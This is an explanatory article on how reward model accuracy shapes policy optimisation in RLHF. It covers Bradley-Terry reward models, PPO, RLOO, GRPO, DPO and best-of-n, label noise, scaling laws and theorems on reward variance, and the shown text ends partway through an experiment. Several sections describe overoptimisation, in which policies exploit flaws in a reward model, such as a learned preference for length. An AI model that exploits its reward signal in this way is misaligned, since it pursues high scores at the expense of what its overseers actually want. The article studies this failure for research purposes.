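# How reward model accuracy affects policy optimisation and the choice of queries in reinforcement learning from human feedback

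## How human preferences become a reward model and then a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. For a language model, they first train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Researchers call this language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt.

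*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern form of the method to 2017 work in which people chose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the training procedure used for ChatGPT.

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), automatically checkable rewards, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is correct, have become the dominant way to improve mathematical and logical reasoning. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) as the two dominant signals where no such check exists. AI models can also write the preference labels at much lower cost, though the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*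 (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model that predicts preferences more accurately yields a better policy, and about whether it is worth choosing which comparisons people label. The answers to both questions depend on details of the pipeline.

### From one choice to a score

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the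 choice. The label would be the same whether the participant preferred the answer for its correctness, its cautious tone or its length.

To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

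Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these predictions, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. The model assumes that one number captures quality and that all annotators share the same scale, which is a strong assumption for a population as varied as PRISM's, with participants from 75 countries.

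The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer removed and a small layer in its place that produces one number. Training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the chosen response scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as strong. When it scores 3 higher, the loss is only 0.05 and the comparison hardly changes the weights.

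For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on 33,000 prompts. To save effort, they showed each contractor four to nine responses at once, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this.

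### From scores to a policy

The policy usually starts as a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. Developers could simply train it to maximise the reward model's score, but the score is only an estimate of what people want, and the policy may find responses that score well and read badly. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

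maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this objective, x is a prompt, y is a response from the policy π, and π_ref is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π_ref, averaged over responses from π. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 0.23 on the reward scale.

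In policy gradient methods, the policy pursues this objective by writing responses to a prompt, which the reward model scores. An update then makes responses that score above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. Human comparisons affect the policy only through these scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method in InstructGPT, trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word) and uses the prediction as its baseline. In PPO, a token also stops contributing to the policy update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction.

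REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does not need the additional network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with a baseline, the average score of the others. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of +4, while the worst has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses within a group. As Lambert explains, it differs from RLOO mainly because it uses PPO's limit on step size and adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

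In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of answers without changing the policy's weights. The KL divergence from the original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n lets researchers test a reward model without a training run, although each answer takes n times as much computation.

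Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy produces the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. DPO inverts this relation to write the reward as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to it are compared. It then puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. These pairs are often off-policy, meaning that they come from a source other than the policy being trained, whereas PPO, RLOO and GRPO mostly use fresh on-policy responses.

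### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy is the usual measure of a reward model's quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of response pairs that the reward model and the true reward rank the same way, so it depends on which pairs are used. Standard benchmarks contain responses from many models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so a reward model that is accurate on a benchmark may be less accurate in training. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so it is separate from reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the policy's likely responses.

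Nobody can observe the true reward. In practice a human label stands in for it, and labels contain errors. Suppose that a label is right with probability q, the reward model is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. The reward model then matches the label when both are right, or when both are wrong, since a pair leaves only one wrong answer to give:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

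A perfect reward model (a = 1) therefore measures q and no more.

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two labellers err independently and each is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.726 when q is about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 84% of the labels. Their reward models matched the labels of the people who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, which implies a true accuracy of about 83% after correcting for label noise. For labellers outside that group, the figure was 69.6%, or about 79% after the same correction. Noise also makes improvements look smaller, since with q at 0.84 each percentage point of true improvement adds only about two thirds of a point to measured accuracy.

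The weak assumption in this calculation is that the labeller and the reward model make errors independently. Both find it harder to judge pairs of responses that are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychology to simulate annotators who mislabel more often as the two scores converge. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with labeller and reward model each right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 60% of the time. Both average 77.5%, for which the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 65%. The actual figure is 71%, because both tend to be right on the same pairs. Agreement between labellers rises for the same reason, so the estimates of 84% and 83% for InstructGPT are probably too high. A reward model can also learn its labellers' systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers. This raises measured accuracy,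 and can push it above q, while making the model worse at ranking responses by real quality.

Some apparent error is disagreement between people. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one annotator's label as a random draw from a population's preferences. If 60% of people prefer response A, a vote for B is a minority opinion, and no reward model can predict from the text alone who will cast it. Similarly, under the Bradley-Terry model, ranking two responses by their true rewards matches only 73% of labels when those rewards differ by 1.

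Early studies found that people often disagreed about which output was best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four outputs, where chance would give 25%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 73% agreement between labellers and researchers on pairs of summaries. Where the team had enough labels, taking the majority of three raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

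*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, all public datasets with human annotators. If 48% of labels were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses, so the highest estimates probably count much real disagreement as error.

Noise in the training labels does less harm than these figures suggest. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that moderate rates of swapping chosen and rejected responses did not significantly reduce reward model accuracy. This is because random swaps at such rates shrink the reward difference between two responses without reversing their order. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A still wins 59% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward difference that fits the data falls from 1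 to about 0.37. Swapped labels in the test set, however, lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect reward model.

### Working around the cost of human labels

Experiments on these questions need many labels, because researchers must compare a policy's outputs repeatedly during training and the effects can be small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a strong reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised policies against these smaller models with PPO or best-of-n. They could then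 compute the gold score at every stage without any human labelling.

The design lets researchers observe a failure that would otherwise need constant human evaluation to detect. As optimisation proceeded, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which in their runs worked like early stopping and did not improve a policy's gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

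The design cannot show whether people would like the final policy better. The gold model is an imperfect predictor of human choices. In InstructGPT, reward models of the same size disagreed with about 30% of the labels from people outside their training group. If the policy exploits a flaw that the gold model and the smaller model share, the experiment records an improvement. Shared flaws are plausible because all the reward models in the study have the GPT-3 architecture. A gold model also scores every response by one fixed standard, whereas annotators differ in what they prefer.

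Clean labels are also unrealistic. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates annotators with large language models, found that without added label noise, the win rate under best-of-n kept rising as n grew. Overoptimisation appeared only when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, the lowest rate they tried that produced it. Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation without label noise, so noise is not a necessary cause. But the contrast means that the choice of simulated judge and the amount of added noise can determine whether an experiment shows overoptimisation.

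Active learning aims to save money on preference labels while still collecting them from people. Lambert mentions preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million as beyond the reach of open research groups, so it matters which comparisons a developer pays for. A query is a prompt with two responses that goes to an annotator. If the current reward model can already predict the answer with near certainty, and that certainty is justified, the label adds little. An active learner starts with a large pool of possible queries, ranks them by a rule called an acquisition function, buys labels for the most promising ones, retrains the reward model and repeats. Liu and colleagues treat this as an experimental design problem in which the developer may also choose which annotator to ask. Selecting queries this way takes computation, while random sampling from the same pool takes almost none, so random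 sampling is the baseline that any such method has to beat.

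## The case that a more accurate reward model yields a better policy

Except in DPO, the policy learns from human comparisons only through the reward model's scores, so a reward model that ranks responses more like people do should steer the policy towards responses people prefer. A short statistical argument quantifies this expectation, and experiments in which a large reward model replaces human judges support much of it.

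### Gold reward plus noise

Suppose that the reward model's score S for a response is the gold reward G, the standard by which the policy is finally judged, plus an error Z:

S = G + Z

Suppose also that, across the policy's responses to a prompt, G and Z follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. A single number then describes how good the reward model is, namely the correlation ρ between score and gold reward. If σ_G and σ_Z are the standard deviations of the gold reward and the error, then

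ρ = σ_G / √(σ_G² + σ_Z²)

Without error ρ is 1, and it approaches 0 as the errors swamp the gold reward.

Accuracy follows from ρ by a geometric argument. Take two responses to the same prompt. The reward model ranks them correctly when the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their gold rewards. Both differences are normal, and their correlation is also ρ. Divide each by its own standard deviation, call the gold difference U, and write the score difference as ρU + √(1 − ρ²)V, where V is independent of U. On a graph with U and V as its axes, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The signs disagree only when it falls inside one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos ρ. Together the wedges fill a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the circle, so

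accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use the same noise model in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, but they leave accuracy as an integral and evaluate it numerically. The arcsine formula gives the integral's exact value. For instance, both expressions give 75% when the error and the gold reward have equal variance.

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model's error raises its score. Gao and colleagues prove that among responses scoring s above the average score, the gold reward is on average only ρ² × s above its own average. The result is exact for normal errors and approximate for errors confined to a narrow range. So when optimisation raises the score, on average a fraction ρ² of the increase is an increase in gold reward.

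For best-of-n, let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.77 for n = 16. The winning score lies on average e_n standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the scores is σ_G/ρ, so

gold gain = ρ² · e_n · σ_G/ρ = ρ · e_n · σ_G

The table's entries are calculated, not measured in experiments. Each accuracy is converted to ρ = sin(π(accuracy − 1/2)), which is then used in these formulas. Gold gains are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

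| Accuracy | ρ | Size of error relative to gold reward (σ_Z/σ_G) | Share of score gain that is real | Gold gain, n = 16 | Gold gain, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.68 | 3.08 |

In the middle row, the best of 16 responses scores 1.77/0.71 = 2.50 above the mean, and half of that, 1.25, is the gold gain.

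Raising the reward model's accuracy from 65% to 75% increases the gold gain by more than half. Drawing more samples is a poor substitute for accuracy, since a 65% model needs about 200 samples to match a 75% model using 16, and more than 5,000 to match a 90% model. The benefit of further accuracy shrinks as accuracy rises. With 16 samples, one more percentage point adds about 0.05 to the gold gain at 65% accuracy and less than 0.02 at 90%.

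Training works similarly. When scores are normally distributed, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective raises their average by √(2 · KL) standard deviations, so

gold gain = ρ · σ_G · √(2 · KL)

At a divergence of about 1.8, the same as best-of-16's, this comes to 1.92ρ standard deviations of gold reward, compared with 1.77ρ for best-of-16 itself. With either method, a more accurate reward model gives a better policy at every level of optimisation, and further optimisation never lowers the gold reward.

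Accuracy in these formulas means agreement with the gold reward, not with noisy labels. For InstructGPT's reward models, the measured accuracy of 72.4% would imply that 42% of any score gain is real, and the noise-corrected accuracy of 83% would imply 74%. The correction probably overshoots, so under the noise model the true share would lie between these two figures.

### Overoptimisation as a curve

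If noise of this kind were the only problem, the gold score would rise linearly with d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score rises more slowly as d grows and then falls.

In one example, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a reward model with 12 million parameters picked among the answers. From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but which has a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 samples it picked an answer about a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold score for a single prompt doesn't change smoothly as the number of samples grows.

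Averages over many prompts do. Gao and colleagues fitted these two forms, where R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model. The researchers found both forms by trial and error, so the fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 before running an experiment up to n = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10), and the curve predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning form has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they doubt that it holds for very small d.

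Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which it occurs.) For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance.

A smaller b therefore lets the policy improve much further before the gold score falls. In best-of-n, halving b doubles both the peak gold score and the distance d at which it occurs, so the KL divergence at the peak, d², quadruples. The peak is even more sensitive to b in reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues give their coefficients only in graphs, so this example uses an illustrative value of a = 1. With b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and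 moves it to a KL divergence of 20.

### What larger reward models and more labels change

With the policy and the training data held fixed, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, and the peak moved further out and higher. In reinforcement learning, a could be held at the same value for every reward model size, so the improvement came entirely from the decrease in b.

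In the fitted reinforcement learning curves, a larger reward model has an advantage only beyond a KL divergence of 1, whereas in the noise model the more accurate reward model leads from the start. The fitted curves for all sizes pass through the same point at d = 1, because the logarithm is zero there and R equals a. Gao and colleagues associate a with ordinary noise, which wastes part of the optimisation but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of b to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. On their reading, larger reward models do better mainly because their errors on unfamiliar responses do less harm.

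More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeated passes over the same data could not replace new comparisons. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes reduced it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The four passes did not improve the gold score either. The values of a and b varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size, and the team found no clean formula for how they depend on data.

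A reward model's size and training data are only indirect evidence of its accuracy. A more direct test compares reward models that reach the same validation loss with different combinations of size and data. Gao and colleagues expected such models to be equally robust to optimisation, and found what they call weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer can judge a reward model solely by how well it predicts held-out labels, however it was built. But the loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, so two models with equal loss can differ in accuracy.

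The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same for both. This suggests that the reward model largely determines how far a policy can be optimised before its gold score falls, though two policy sizes are thin evidence.

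That distance is not comparable across methods, however. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, because each PPO update starts from the already altered policy and some of the movement affects neither the gold score nor the small reward model's score. When the two scores were plotted against each other, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher.

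### Later work on the curves

DPO produces a similar curve, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and finds that the reinforcement learning form fits the trained policy's win rate with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fits about as well as the reinforcement learning form, so we can't tell from these data whether the bend is logarithmic.

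The missing formula for data is the subject of a more recent revision. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many draws from a normal distribution. Suppose that a developer has M comparisons, and that a fraction p of all possible responses would be a candidate answer to any given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data carry no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't do better on average than picking the best of about 2pM draws, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A limit K on the KL divergence imposes a second ceiling, the σ√(2K) that a perfect reward model reaches in the noise model. Together these give

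gold gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The paper also constructs a set of comparisons for which the best policy comes within a constant factor of this ceiling, even when the labels are noisy.

According to the formula, developers should let K grow like log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, the number of samples worth drawing grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

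To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. When that model was trained on noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger reward models, trained on clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

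Whichever form is right, gains grow very slowly with data. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) increases by only 40%. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the experiment measured the value of variety as much as of quantity. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. They trained no policies, though they got similar results when they reweighted sampled responses to imitate KL-penalised training. The gold scores were skewed on the four prompts they examined, so the slow growth doesn't seem to depend on the scores being exactly normally distributed.

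Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with 79% of the vote-based rankings on held-out pairs of human-written stories. The team trained smaller judges on the large judge's labels, used them to pick the better story in each pair of new stories from the policy, and then trained the policy on those choices with DPO.

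Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a policy of 4 billion parameters and judges that answer directly, the policy's peak rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between 1,488 and 1,719 means that the gold judge prefers the better policy's story about 79% of the time. Judges that reason before answering also gained from size, but less regularly, and the 14-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than the direct ones, yet usually produced worse policies. These results are therefore better evidence that a larger reward model helps than that a more accurate one does.

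### Perfect accuracy and best-of-n

Razin and colleagues prove that in best-of-n sampling, no reward model can outperform a perfectly accurate one, whatever the policy, the prompt or n. A perfectly accurate model ranks any n candidates as the gold reward does, so it returns the best of them. Another reward model might pick the same candidate but can't pick a better one. Because this is true of every possible set of candidates, it is also true on average. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

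A less accurate reward model can select a better response than a more accurate one. Suppose four candidates have gold rewards of 10, 2, 1 and 0. One reward model ranks the best candidate first but reverses the order of the other three. It orders only three of the six pairs correctly (50%), yet it selects the response worth 10. Another reward model swaps only the top two candidates, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly (83%) but selects the response worth 2. In the noise model, such cases average out because errors are as likely among good responses as among bad ones. Whether each gain in accuracy helps therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

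The proof also covers only best-of-n, and policy gradient training can behave differently. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable for policy gradient training. In their experiments, which used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard, policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. They also note that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit in long training runs.

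### What the argument assumes

The noise model assumes that errors are independent of quality. If the two were correlated but score and gold reward remained jointly normal, the formulas for accuracy and gold gain would still hold with the new value of ρ. The argument fails when the relationship between score and gold reward changes as scores rise. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to reward length, which works until answers are long enough that more length adds nothing. Optimisation pushes the policy past that point, and measuring accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal the problem.

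Errors must also have thin tails, meaning very large ones are extremely rare. A normally distributed error inflates a response's score by more than three standard deviations only about once in 740 responses. If huge errors were more common, the highest scores would go mostly to badly overrated responses, and stronger selection would favour these responses even more.

Accuracy has to be measured on the responses among which the policy is choosing. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. On a benchmark with responses from weak and strong models, the gold reward might have a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model would rank 85% of pairs correctly. A single policy's answers to a prompt are more alike. If their gold rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same reward model ranks only 65% of pairs correctly, and this lower accuracy determines the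 gain from best-of-n.

Training also moves the policy away from the responses on which developers measured the reward model's accuracy. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. If k successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, the final gold score is higher by b · d · log k than with a single reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 as before, a policy that travels to d = 4 gains 1.2 under one reward model and 2.6 if the developer retrains the reward model once, halfway. The estimate can hold only up to some number of retrainings, since otherwise the gold score would grow without limit.

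## The case that accuracy alone does not make a good reward model

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, which is all that accuracy measures. Policy gradient training uses the scores themselves, so a response that scores 0.01 higher than another is reinforced much less than one that scores 1 higher. Razin and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy very slowly.

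### How score gaps set the size of an update

Take a single prompt and a policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit θ_y, for each possible response y. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_y = e^(θ_y) / Σ_z e^(θ_z)

Raising θ_y increases p_y at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) and lowers every other probability p_z at the rate p_z·p_y. The policy's average score is r̄ = Σ p_z·r_z, and collecting the terms gives its gradient:

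∂r̄/∂θ_y = p_y · (r_y − r̄)

Each logit therefore moves in proportion to p_y(r_y − r̄), the response's probability times its advantage over the average score. If the likely responses all score about the same, every logit moves slowly, because the likely responses score close to the average and the others have little probability. The squared length of the gradient is Σ p_y²(r_y − r̄)². Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most Σ p_y(r_y − r̄)², the reward variance. So the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the reward.

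Reward variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy.

The same formula describes the effect on the gold reward g. Each logit moves at the rate p_y(r_y − r̄), and each unit of movement changes the average gold reward by p_y(g_y − ḡ), so

rate of gold gain = Σ p_y² · (r_y − r̄) · (g_y − ḡ)

### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

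Suppose a policy can give three responses, and two reward models score them.

| Response | Probability | Gold reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.00 | −1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks only A and B correctly, so its accuracy is one in three. The average gold reward starts at 0.404. The average score is 0.5099 under model 1 and 0.48 under model 2.

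Under model 1, responses A, B and C contribute 0.000505, 0.000005 and 0.000029 to the rate of gold gain, a total of 0.00054. Under model 2 they contribute 0.02448, 0.02447 and −0.00009, a total of 0.0489. Model 2 raises the gold reward about 90 times faster at first. Part of this difference comes from scale, since model 2's scores span a range of 2 and model 1's a range of 0.5. Stretching model 1's scores to the same range makes its gain four times faster, but model 2's gain is still about 23 times faster than model 1's.

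Model 2's policy leads only at first. Training time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Solving the equations for very small updates, with no KL penalty and both models on the same range, shows that model 2's policy reaches an average gold reward of 0.5 at time 2.3, and model 1's policy does so at about 33. Model 1's policy has overtaken model 2's by about time 36 and continues towards C and a gold reward of 1.0, while model 2's policy settles on B and never gets past 0.6.

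Variance explains only part of model 2's early lead. If both models had equal variance, model 2 would still be more than eight times faster at the start, because about 98% of model 1's variance comes from C, which the policy produces 1% of the time. C contributes to the variance in proportion to its probability, but to the gold gain in proportion to its probability squared. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high.

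With a KL penalty, small gaps between scores also limit how far training can move the policy. With model 1's original scores and β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective raises the probability of B relative to A by a factor of only 1.1, and still gives A or B 41% of the time.

### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues analyse t_γ, the training time until the average gold reward for a prompt has risen by γ. Their first theorem sets a floor under it:

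t_γ ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor c depends on γ, on the KL coefficient, on the maximum response length and on how strongly the policy's parameters affect its logits. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the floor tenfold. The floor applies to a gain in any reward, including the reward model's own score. When variance is low, the gradient is small at the start of training. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

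The bound shows how training time scales, but it is far too loose to predict how long training takes. The factor c involves dividing by eight times the squared response length, which is about 2 million for 512 tokens. Even in the simple three-response example, where a tighter version with V^(−1/2) holds, the bound gives a minimum time of about 0.5 for model 1 on the stretched scale, while the actual time is 33.

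According to the second theorem, for any starting policy, any time T and a suitable γ, there are two reward models such that

- the first has an accuracy of 1 and t_γ ≥ T
- the second has an accuracy of at most 2/N and t_γ ≤ C / p(y*)

Here N is the number of possible responses, y* is a response whose gold reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ, p(y*) is its starting probability, and C depends on γ. The first model ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie within a tiny interval. The second gives y* a score of 1 and every other response a score near zero, in reverse order. Its accuracy is close to zero, but it correctly places y* far above the other responses.

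The full version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, whichever model is more accurate. It therefore shows that accuracy does not determine speed, but it does not imply that inaccuracy helps. "Fast" is also relative here, because one particular answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny starting probability, so C / p(y*) can be enormous. The theorem guarantees that this time is finite, while the other model's time can be made arbitrarily long.

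Under the third theorem, the better reward model depends on the starting policy. For two good responses, y₁ and y₂, one reward model scores y₁ at 1 and everything else at −1, and the other does the same for y₂. A policy that produces y₁ with at least some constant probability, but y₂ with probability at most 1/T², learns in bounded time with the first model and needs time proportional to T with the second. For a policy with these probabilities swapped, the second model is the faster one. Both policies start with the same average gold reward, so the difference is not due to one being better. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy can't reflect this dependence.

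The first theorem covers ordinary language models, which generate text token by token with a neural network. The second and third require tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every whole response, as in the example. Training a tabular policy on one good answer does not make similar answers more likely. All three theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which are averaged over every possible response. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.

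### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on example answers from AlpacaFarm. They used ArmoRM as the gold reward, in place of human labellers, to relabel UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from many models. They used 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train policies with RLOO, sampling two responses per prompt.

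Five of the six reward models were trained on comparisons from different mixes of sources. The two responses in each comparison came from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the model's accuracy is perfect, but it makes the differences between scores on those prompts very small.

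| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

On-policy accuracy is measured on pairs of responses sampled from the starting policy, and off-policy accuracy is measured on UltraFeedback's pairs. Across the five trained reward models, one mostly falls as the other rises. A developer who chose by off-policy accuracy would pick the model trained without on-policy pairs, which is the worst of the five at ranking the responses it will score during policy training.

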